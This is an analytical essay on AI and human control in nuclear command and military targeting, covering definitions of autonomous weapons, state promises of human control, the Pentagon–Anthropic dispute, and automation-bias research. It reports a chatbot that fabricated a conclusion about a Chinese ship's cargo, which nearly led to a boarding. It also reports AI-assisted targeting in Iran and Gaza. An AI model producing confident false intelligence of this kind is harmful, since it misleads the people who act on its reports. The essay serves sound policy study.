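Khodorkovsky's own article contains some evidence that people can respond quite differently from automatic equipment. The Soviet missile forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake, in an incident he dates to the 1970s. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others realised that the command was an error. If the same message had gone to automatic equipment, every division would have responded.

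But those officers presumably had good reasons for doubt, since nothing else suggested that a war had started. A crew under Kosvinsky Kamen would see explosions on its instruments and hear nothing from Moscow, and would have few ways to check either. Human judgment is probably most valuable early in the chain, where people still have information that the equipment lacks. Podvig is similarly more worried about automating the assessment of early-warning data and, in Russia's case, the preliminary command. In automatic mode, that command would be the last human decision, and the leaders could have made it before the first explosion.

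Russia Matters' *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* quotes a 2023 post arguing that AI makes little difference, because computers already process the information behind nuclear decisions and AI differs only in degree. According to the post, the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition doesn't mention AI, and it includes weapons that an operator is watching and could stop. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. It doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons. The directive doesn't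 ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

China has proposed a much narrower category. In papers to the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five characteristics of the systems it considers unacceptable:

- they are lethal
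- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets
- they learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expected

A weapon with a working off switch would fall outside this category, even if it chose its own targets. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so a ban on these terms would restrict China very little.

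British military doctrine set an even stricter standard in 2017, describing an autonomous system as capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action. No weapon could do that then, so the government could truthfully say it had no autonomous weapons. Since 2022 it has instead opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Under the current wording, officials could permit or forbid the same weapon depending on what human involvement they consider appropriate in the circumstances.

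The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps. States asked the negotiating group to finish its work in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The chair's May 2025 draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Like the American definition, this definition doesn't require AI. It excludes unarmed systems and software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Russia has told the group that it would also exclude munitions and count only unmanned systems that carry out their missions without any operator involvement.

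Perimeter in automatic mode fits these definitions badly. Planners choose the targets of nuclear missiles long before a war, so the system wouldn't identify or select any. Under the American directive, it would look more like a semi-autonomous weapon, because it would strike only targets that people had selected. The definitions were designed for drones and missiles that search an area for something to hit, so they focus on the choice of target. The more important choice with a nuclear arsenal is whether to fire at all, and a machine could make that choice without counting as an autonomous weapon.

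*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), another European Leadership Network paper, avoids this problem by grading systems on how much human supervision they have. It calls a system semi-autonomous if crucial decisions require human intervention, and fully autonomous if it can make decisions and operate without any. On this scale, Perimeter with its crew would be semi-autonomous, and the automatic version would be fully autonomous. But this meaning of "semi-autonomous" is roughly Karakayev's meaning of "automated", and it differs from the Pentagon's meaning of "semi-autonomous".

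### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US defence department fell out with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, partly over "fully autonomous weapons". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

In a statement of Anthropic's position on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He did not object to them in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but he said that current AI was not reliable enough and that proper safeguards did not yet exist.

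Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, wrote that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He also said it would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth then moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

The dispute was mainly about who could set the limits rather than what the words meant. Amodei's definition is close to the one in the department's directive, and both sides said they did not want AI to run such weapons then. If the definition had been the obstacle, they could have copied the directive's wording into the contract.

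The wording still affected what each side was offering. Almost every weapon has some human involvement, if only because someone has to switch it on, so the department could keep Parnell's assurance and still build weapons that are autonomous under its directive. Anthropic's exception may also have been narrower than it sounded. The Washington Post reported that the two sides had argued about whether Claude could help stop an incoming nuclear missile, and Anthropic responded that it had agreed to missile-defence uses. But a missile-defence battery that fires without waiting for approval is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

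OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time but published a different kind of clause, which bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. How much the clause forbids depends largely on the directive, which the department can rewrite.

### Two separate scales

A landmine and a missile-defence battery can both kill without anyone approving the particular target. A crew can set a Patriot battery to fire automatically because incoming missiles may leave too little time to approve each shot. The crew can still intervene, whereas nobody supervises a mine once it has been laid.

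An AI targeting aid is nearly the opposite of a mine because it contains far more AI than the other systems but can't fire at anything. A trained model searches drone video for vehicles, marks the likely tanks and ranks them, and an officer approves or rejects each strike. The table shows how many human actions each system requires, but not how carefully people think before taking them.

| System | How much AI | How much human action |
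|---|---|---|
| Landmine | None | Someone lays and arms it, and nobody acts after that |
| Missile-defence battery in automatic mode | Little or none, because hand-written rules can classify tracks and assign interceptors | The crew turns the mode on and can stop it, but doesn't approve each shot |
| Perimeter with its crew | None needed | Leaders issue the preliminary command, and officers later give the launch order |
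| Perimeter in automatic mode | None needed | Leaders choose the mode and issue the preliminary command, and nobody acts after that |
| AI targeting aid | A great deal | An officer approves every strike |

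## What promises of human control cover: the launch order or the information behind it

Some governments promise human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, while others promise it over every action "critical to informing and executing" that decision. Under the first promise, software could assess an attack, write the president's briefing and rank the strike options, as long as a person gives the order. The word "informing" seems to extend the second promise to those earlier steps, but no government has spelled out what a person must do at each of them.

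American military doctrine helps show how much the phrases differ in scope. It divides nuclear command into five functions, which Shanahan (2025) lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, decision-making, and directing the forces once the president has decided. "The decision to use" corresponds to decision-making. "Informing" adds monitoring and probably planning, while "executing" adds the direction of forces. Even "decision" is broader than it sounds, because the doctrine's decision-making function includes assessment and consultation before the choice. But a Chinese official who promises control over the decision has no reason to use the American definition.

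### Informing and executing

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. As Shanahan quotes it, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, which they called long-standing policy. The US Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions. It specified the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so the promise also covers an order to stop.

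Neither promise mentions AI. This makes them broader, because officials cannot avoid them by arguing that a program is too simple to count as AI.

The rest of the promise is harder to interpret. An infrared satellite detects a missile's exhaust without human involvement, and its signal helps inform the president. If the promise required a human action at every such step, the United States would already have been breaking it when it was published. A more sensible reading is that somebody must act between the sensor and the president, as the warning teams do when they report how confident they are. Under that reading, though, a government could give software more and more of the work before the report and still keep its promise by having one officer confirm the result.

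Britain's 2022 Defence AI Strategy promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. Political control is mostly about who is in charge, so this is closer to a promise about authorisation than about warning or advice. The wording also allows for AI somewhere in the strategic systems.

In October 2024 the Biden administration turned the American promise into an instruction to agencies. Its framework for AI in national security prohibited them from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. STRATCOM has since described a large role for AI in informing those decisions. In March 2026 its commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and enabled "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams",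 according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This is consistent with the promise if officers still assess what the software produces. But when software interprets the data as well as sorting them, whether the promise is kept depends on how much those officers can still check.

### The missing nuclear clause

The United States tried to get other countries to adopt the wider wording. Its February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration on military AI asked states to maintain human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The version that dozens of governments have endorsed since November 2023 omits that clause and, as Shanahan points out, does not mention nuclear weapons, so endorsing it involves no promise about nuclear command.

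Removing the clause may have made the declaration easier to sign. Most of the signatories have no nuclear weapons, and some may not have wanted to endorse rules for using them properly. The clause next appeared in the Blueprint for Action, which about 60 countries endorsed at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. The Blueprint repeated the "informing and executing" wording but addressed this concern by adding that it was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, and the organisers had not invited Russia.

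Support had shrunk by the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China both declined. Refusal to sign a general text on military AI is weak evidence of a government's nuclear policy. Still, these summits had been the main place where states without nuclear weapons could get nuclear-armed states to agree to the wider wording.

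### What China and Russia have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had joined the United States in such a statement. They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but they did not say what that meant for early warning or planning.

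The United States thus promised less in its agreement with China than it had promised alone. The narrower phrase may have been the most that China would accept. China has been building the satellites and radars that would let it launch on warning, and a promise about "informing" would have covered the software that interprets their data. China's 2021 position paper on military AI asked states to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control, wording that is hard to extend to advisory software or a warning display.

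Russia's nuclear doctrine contains no comparable promise about AI. The doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, states that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, which settles who may authorise a launch. It also lists conditions in which Russia might use them, including the arrival of reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. It does not specify who or what determines that the information is reliable. Officers do this now, according to the head of Russia's main warning centre, but a program could take over the task without an amendment to the doctrine.

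The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises all emphasise human oversight. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* found in 2023 that all five accepted the idea of keeping humans in the loop, but that it was unclear how far their interpretations overlapped.

### Positive human actions

Congress used different wording in section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section lists three ways it might do so: by affecting how the weapons work, by interfering with the checks that show an order is genuine, or by weakening the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

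A positive action is something a person does, as opposed to failing to object. If software would launch missiles unless an officer pressed "cancel" within a minute, a person would be in the loop in some sense, but no one would have taken a positive action. The section therefore rules out an arrangement that vaguer promises might allow. But "execution" begins when the president has decided, so the section doesn't cover the warning or the briefing. It is also a statement of policy with no penalty.

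A 2023 bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have gone further by denying federal money for any autonomous weapon that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". Its sponsors defined that as human control over selecting and engaging targets and over the time, location and manner of use. The definition is unusually precise, but it covers only the strike. A president who controlled every part of the strike but ordered it because of a false warning would still have had meaningful human control under this definition.

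### The General Assembly's resolution

Mexico proposed the UN's first resolution on AI in nuclear command in 2025, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. Its wording is broader than that of any national promise. In the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demand "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems as a whole, not just over "critical" actions, and whether or not the systems contain AI.

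The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The phrase most naturally means that a machine must not order a launch by itself. But a warning program that reports an attack starts the process in which a president decides, so a strict reader could say it initiates a decision every time it raises an alarm.

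In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly expressed concern about "artificial intelligence-driven decision-making", so its members evidently did not think that AI only processes information. They also quoted both rival phrases, crediting China and the United States with the promise about "the decision to use" and only France and Britain with the one about "informing and executing". The United States had also made the second promise, in the joint paper of 2022. A diplomat who read only the resolution would think that the United States had promised less than its allies, though the omission does not prove that Washington has abandoned the wider wording.

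The resolution does not define artificial intelligence or human control, or explain how oversight differs from control. These gaps would matter more in a treaty, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states even when they contain the word "demands". Mexico's delegate stressed when presenting the draft that it created no new process or mechanism (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

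The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, and the final vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight opponents in committee as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. According to Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. France and Britain voted against its demand for human control even though the text quoted their own promise to maintain such control.

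States could reasonably have objected to the undefined terms, since a state can't easily tell whether it is complying with a demand for "oversight" of every part of its system. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists two separate votes on individual paragraphs. The Assembly approved the preamble's account of AI's technical limits, including malfunctions, biases and "hallucinations", by 104 votes to 7 with 47 abstentions. It approved putting the subject on the agenda again in 2026 by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. States did not vote separately on the demand for human control. This pattern suggests that the description of AI as unreliable, and the prospect of a yearly UN debate, bothered some governments at least as much as the missing definitions. The evidence is weak, because a state that disliked the central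 demand could vote against the whole resolution.

The United States opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote*, it promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and called American practice the "gold standard". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, thinks the same outlook lay behind the American vote on the nuclear text. That outlook can't explain the French and British votes. The United Nations list of states that opposed the companion resolution or abstained on it includes neither country, so they seem to have objected to something specific to the nuclear text.

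Mexico was still promoting the idea in November 2026, when the subject was back on the Assembly's agenda. *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026) reports that Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, wanted AI never to make decisions involving weapons of mass destruction and humans always to take part in any decision to use them. His summary is closer to the Biden–Xi wording than to Mexico's own resolution, which covers the entire command system.

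On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Most governments that support the broadest wording have no nuclear command system to apply it to.

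### Five uses of software under four promises

The table shows how the main commitments apply to five uses of software. "Covered" means the wording calls for human control or involvement in that use, not that it forbids the software. The Political Declaration has no column because its final text contains no nuclear promise.

| Use of software | "Informing and executing" (France, UK, US) | "The decision to use" (China, US) | US defence act for 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 |
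|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based warning alarm | Covered, because a warning informs the president however simple the software is | Not covered, because an alarm doesn't choose a response | Not covered, because the alarm comes before any order | Covered, because the demand includes systems without AI |
| Trained missile classifier | Covered if the warning relies on its labels, since it is then "critical" | Not covered, because a label isn't a decision to use weapons | Not covered, because it comes before any order | Covered, because it is AI inside a warning system |
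| Language-model briefing for a president | Covered, because briefing is informing in the plainest sense | Unclear, because the president decides but may know only what the briefing contains | Not covered, because it comes before any order | Unclear, because the model may run on an office or intelligence network outside nuclear command |
| Ranked list of strike options | Covered, because the list informs the choice of attack | Unclear, because "the decision" may or may not include narrowing the options | Not covered, because ranking isn't execution | Covered if the planning software is part of nuclear command |
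| Automatic launch | Covered, because nobody would execute the order | Covered, unless switching on the automatic mode in advance counts as the decision | Unclear, because it removes the human action but may not use AI | Covered, because a machine would start the use of weapons by itself |

The answers in the bottom row are less certain than they look. Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter that leaders would have switched to automatic retaliation before an attack. A government with such a system could argue that its leaders had made a conditional decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the machine only checked whether the condition was met. The Biden–Xi wording doesn't specify when humans must make the decision. Section 1638 has a different gap because it applies to AI, and a few electrical relays could carry out the launch rule without AI.

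"Informing and executing" covers the most uses in the table, but it is also the least definite about what has to happen. A president who reads a language model's briefing is involved in being informed. If that is enough, a government can keep the promise without anyone else checking the briefing. The published wording would also fit a requirement that an analyst compare every claim with its source, which would offer much more protection but take much longer.

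### Why defining AI is awkward for a treaty

UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* describes how a House of Lords committee urged the British government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Under a broad definition of AI, the ban would cover software that warning centres already rely on, such as the missile-tracking filter described earlier. No nuclear-armed state would switch that software off, and doing so would be more dangerous, because officers would then have only a few minutes to judge raw sensor readings.

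A narrower definition of AI, such as systems that learn from data, would exclude hand-written rules, even one that launched missiles. Negotiators could instead narrow the ban by use and prohibit AI only from giving the launch order. That would permit existing software, but it would also permit every use in the table except automatic launch. Almost all the uses that governments are pursuing are in warning, analysis and planning.

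Experts already appear to contradict each other because they lack a shared definition of AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. That same year, the Federation of American Scientists described rule-based AI as already in use in such systems. They can both be right if Shanahan meant newer, trained systems. A treaty that did not define AI would let each government choose the meaning that suited it.

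*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers agree to a moratorium on high-risk models in nuclear command, using a scoring system to determine which models are high-risk. These would include large language models, because they are opaque and unreliable. A scoring system is more flexible than a list of techniques, but much of the risk comes from where engineers connect a model. The same language model might score low when it drafts maintenance reports and high when it drafts a president's briefing, so governments would have to score each use and tell one another about uses they normally keep secret.

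A rule about AI in nuclear command can also miss software used outside the command system. Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a language model to summarise two hundred intercepted messages, and the summary contains a false claim that Russia is dispersing its mobile missiles. The analyst's report goes to STRATCOM, where staff start to expect an attack. An officer then briefs the president in his own words. The command system itself contained no AI, so even a complete ban on AI there would have made no difference. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first central AI office, considers such indirect routes a more immediate and more underestimated risk than a machine launching missiles. The decision-makers may not know that AI shaped what they were told.

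### Rules that don't depend on a definition

Rules could avoid the problem by specifying what people must do, without mentioning the technology. Congress's phrase "positive human actions" could apply to warning as well as execution. For example, a rule might forbid warning teams from reporting high confidence until an officer had looked at readings from two types of sensor and recorded why they showed an attack. The rule would apply whether the alert came from a language model, a tracking filter or a wiring fault. But an officer could perform the required actions without thinking, especially when the software is nearly always right and there are only a few minutes to respond.

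Independent data would give the officer evidence to weigh. The United States has long looked for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, before treating an attack as real. AI could weaken this safeguard even if both sensors stay in place. In the earlier peacetime example, a satellite alarm meant a 1% chance of attack, and an independent radar alarm raised it to about 91%. Suppose engineers run both sets of data through the same program, and a fault in it causes 1 in 10 of the satellite's false alarms and, each time, makes the radar report an attack too. Out of roughly 10,000 false satellite alarms, the radar would now confirm about 1,010 instead of 10, while still confirming 98 of the 99 real ones. The probability of an attack after both alarms would then be 98 / (98 + 1,010), or about 9%.

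Two sensors are therefore much less useful if they share software. A useful rule would require at least one source of data to reach the officers without passing through the program that produced the warning. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had such a source and used it to recognise the false alarms. The drawback is that somebody has to maintain a second, older path and train people to read its data, which is the kind of duplication that new fusion software is supposed to remove.

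Disclosure would help with the analyst's summary. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. A president who knew that a claim came from a model could at least ask who had checked it. But Shanahan also expects AI-written material to end up in broader assessments without attribution. After a report has passed through several offices, its last author may not know that AI wrote part of it.

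The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues for reviewing the whole system instead of writing a rule for each part. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. The article's author, Isabelle Williams, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take AI into account. She thinks older reviews assumed, among other things, that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, which may no longer be true.

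Reviewers could trace how a model's output reaches the president without first settling whether the model is AI. They could also discover that two supposedly independent sensors rely on the same program, which a general promise of human control would not reveal. Each government can start such a review without waiting for a treaty. Reviewers would still have trouble estimating how often a system fails, because even a modest claim that false alarms are rare takes years of operation without one to support. Even a thorough review would not reassure an adversary if it were kept secret.

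### The trouble with verification

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors have counted warheads under past treaties, but neither method works well for software. Inspectors in a command post could see that an officer has a key to turn, but not whether engineers had built a way to bypass it. If they read a program, its owners could replace it the next day. Few governments would let them read it anyway, because an adversary who understood a warning system would learn how to fool it.

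On transparency, the General Assembly only urged nuclear-armed states to inform the relevant forums voluntarily about their policies and how they carry them out, "without prejudice to national security". States could do some of this without revealing code, by publishing which steps require a human action or by demonstrating a procedure in an exercise. This would show that a safeguard is part of the written procedure or worked in the exercise, but not that a government would keep using it in a crisis, when the pressure to save time is greatest.

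A promise of human control over "informing" a launch decision needs verification more than a promise about the launch order does. Leaders have a strong reason of their own to keep control over the launch order, since few would want to give up that power or be destroyed by their own machine's mistake. An adversary can therefore put some trust in that promise without inspecting anything. Leaders have less reason to keep slow human checks in the warning system, particularly if they believe that a rival has dropped its own. A promise about "informing" is also harder to verify, because it concerns software and the daily habits of officers.

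## Whether people still decide when a machine prepares the information

A government that promises human control over the information behind a launch relies on officers to notice when the software is wrong. They could fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. Researchers have measured both, though mostly in tasks much simpler than nuclear warning.

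### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

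After each answer, the participant usually received advice and could change the answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answers 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that after advice from the algorithm, people with almost no background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those who knew a little and 16% for those who knew the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants also switched more in harder rounds and less if they had done well in practice. They followed the algorithm more often than the human adviser when the adviser was still being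 tested, but followed the human more often when the adviser had been extensively tested.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so most people had good reason to want help. The study is better evidence about who takes a machine's advice than about how often people take bad advice.

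In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted the mistakes. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

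| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 9.0% of rounds | 3.9% of rounds |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was right | 45.1% of rounds | 44.4% of rounds |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row counts only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the AI misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. Cadets also switched much more readily when the adviser was well tested, but whether it was a person or a machine made little difference.

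Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI probably helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Timing might also explain some of the difference, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after many people had seen ChatGPT present wrong answers as fact. The cadets were also students answering for a little course credit, and no real aircraft were involved.

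The third row probably exaggerates how much both groups distrust machines. Kahn and colleagues read it as showing that both distrust machines far more than they over-trust them, and they describe the cases it counts as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds, and the analysis includes 516. So it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also point out that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

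People have died in real operations both when crews rejected correct information from a machine and when they relied on a machine that was wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation found that the system showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot air-defence batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of leaving the batteries on their automatic settings.

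Better software doesn't necessarily prevent automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has repeatedly seen a program be right has less reason to check its next result.

The advice in the aircraft experiments was also just a label, friendly or enemy. A language model can give a page of reasons, some of which may also be false, and checking them could take far longer than looking at an aircraft's wing.

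### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises their account. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

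Readers of the report believed it and began planning to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found that an analyst had produced it with AI, and stopped. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

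The Pentagon has not given its own version. Schuler writes that it did not respond to CNN's request for comment, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) says it declined to comment. Later articles such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) rely on CNN's four sources and don't independently confirm the story.

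Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but it fits the people planning the boarding less well, because they apparently didn't know a chatbot was involved. They trusted a colleague's report in a familiar format. Training them to be wary of AI would have done little good unless the report had disclosed that AI helped write it. Shanahan wants this kind of disclosure required for assessments that support nuclear options.

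People produced false intelligence long before AI. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (环球时报), reports that some Chinese social media users accused the US military of blaming AI for its own failings. The article gives the claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and the bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan as earlier examples. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford, made a similar point to Keating. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources.

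It is also unclear why officials took a second look. If a rule required them to trace the sources before any boarding, the safeguard worked, but if somebody just happened to become suspicious, the next false report might get through. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and intelligence agencies, and organisations use different systems and safety procedures. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has been pressing the armed forces since January to become "AI-first".

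### Targeting in the Iran war

American forces used software to help prepare thousands of targets for bombing in Iran. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which uses image recognition and merged data to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that Maven got information to senior commanders within minutes instead of hours or days. Before the war, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven had matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

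American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times, which cites The Washington Post. One was a primary school in the town of Minab. Keating puts the death toll at more than 150, mostly children, and Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* puts it at 175 to 180.

The early findings mostly concern bad data. Sources briefed on them told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show the building was now a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: someone had missed an analyst's note identifying the school, and some military systems did not share data.

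Whether AI contributed is disputed. Gizmodo reported that anonymous officials thought it "unlikely" and suspected human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard the same from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Some of these people may have had an interest in protecting the programme, but their account is plausible, since an out-of-date database entry is wrong whether a person or a program reads it. Desmarais (2026), in *AI on the battlefield*, describes media reports that the military also used Claude, but these do not show that Claude was involved in the school strike.

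Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said that they had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets, and insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news. Military Times reported that the central question in the inquiries was whether a human had verified the target. Approval alone doesn't establish that, because someone can approve a strike on a building without knowing that it is a school.

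Keating writes that Palantir later changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This suggests the company thought software could help catch such errors, though it is not evidence that Maven caused this one.

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were also concerned about AI reducing the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These warnings did not measure how long anyone spent on a target.

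The number of strikes can't fill that gap. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people work at once, and planners choose many targets before a war begins. The number of staff matters more. If 2,000 people each worked eight hours on 1,000 targets, each target would get 16 hours of staff time. With twenty people, it would get less than ten minutes. Nobody has published evidence that only twenty people handled the first day in Iran, but the example shows how little attention each target could get if commanders used all the staff time Maven saves to cut staff or add targets.

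### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target. According to Keating's summary of the reporting, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" although the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If both upper figures were right, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

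The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides agree that the software existed but disagree about what it did and how carefully people checked its output.

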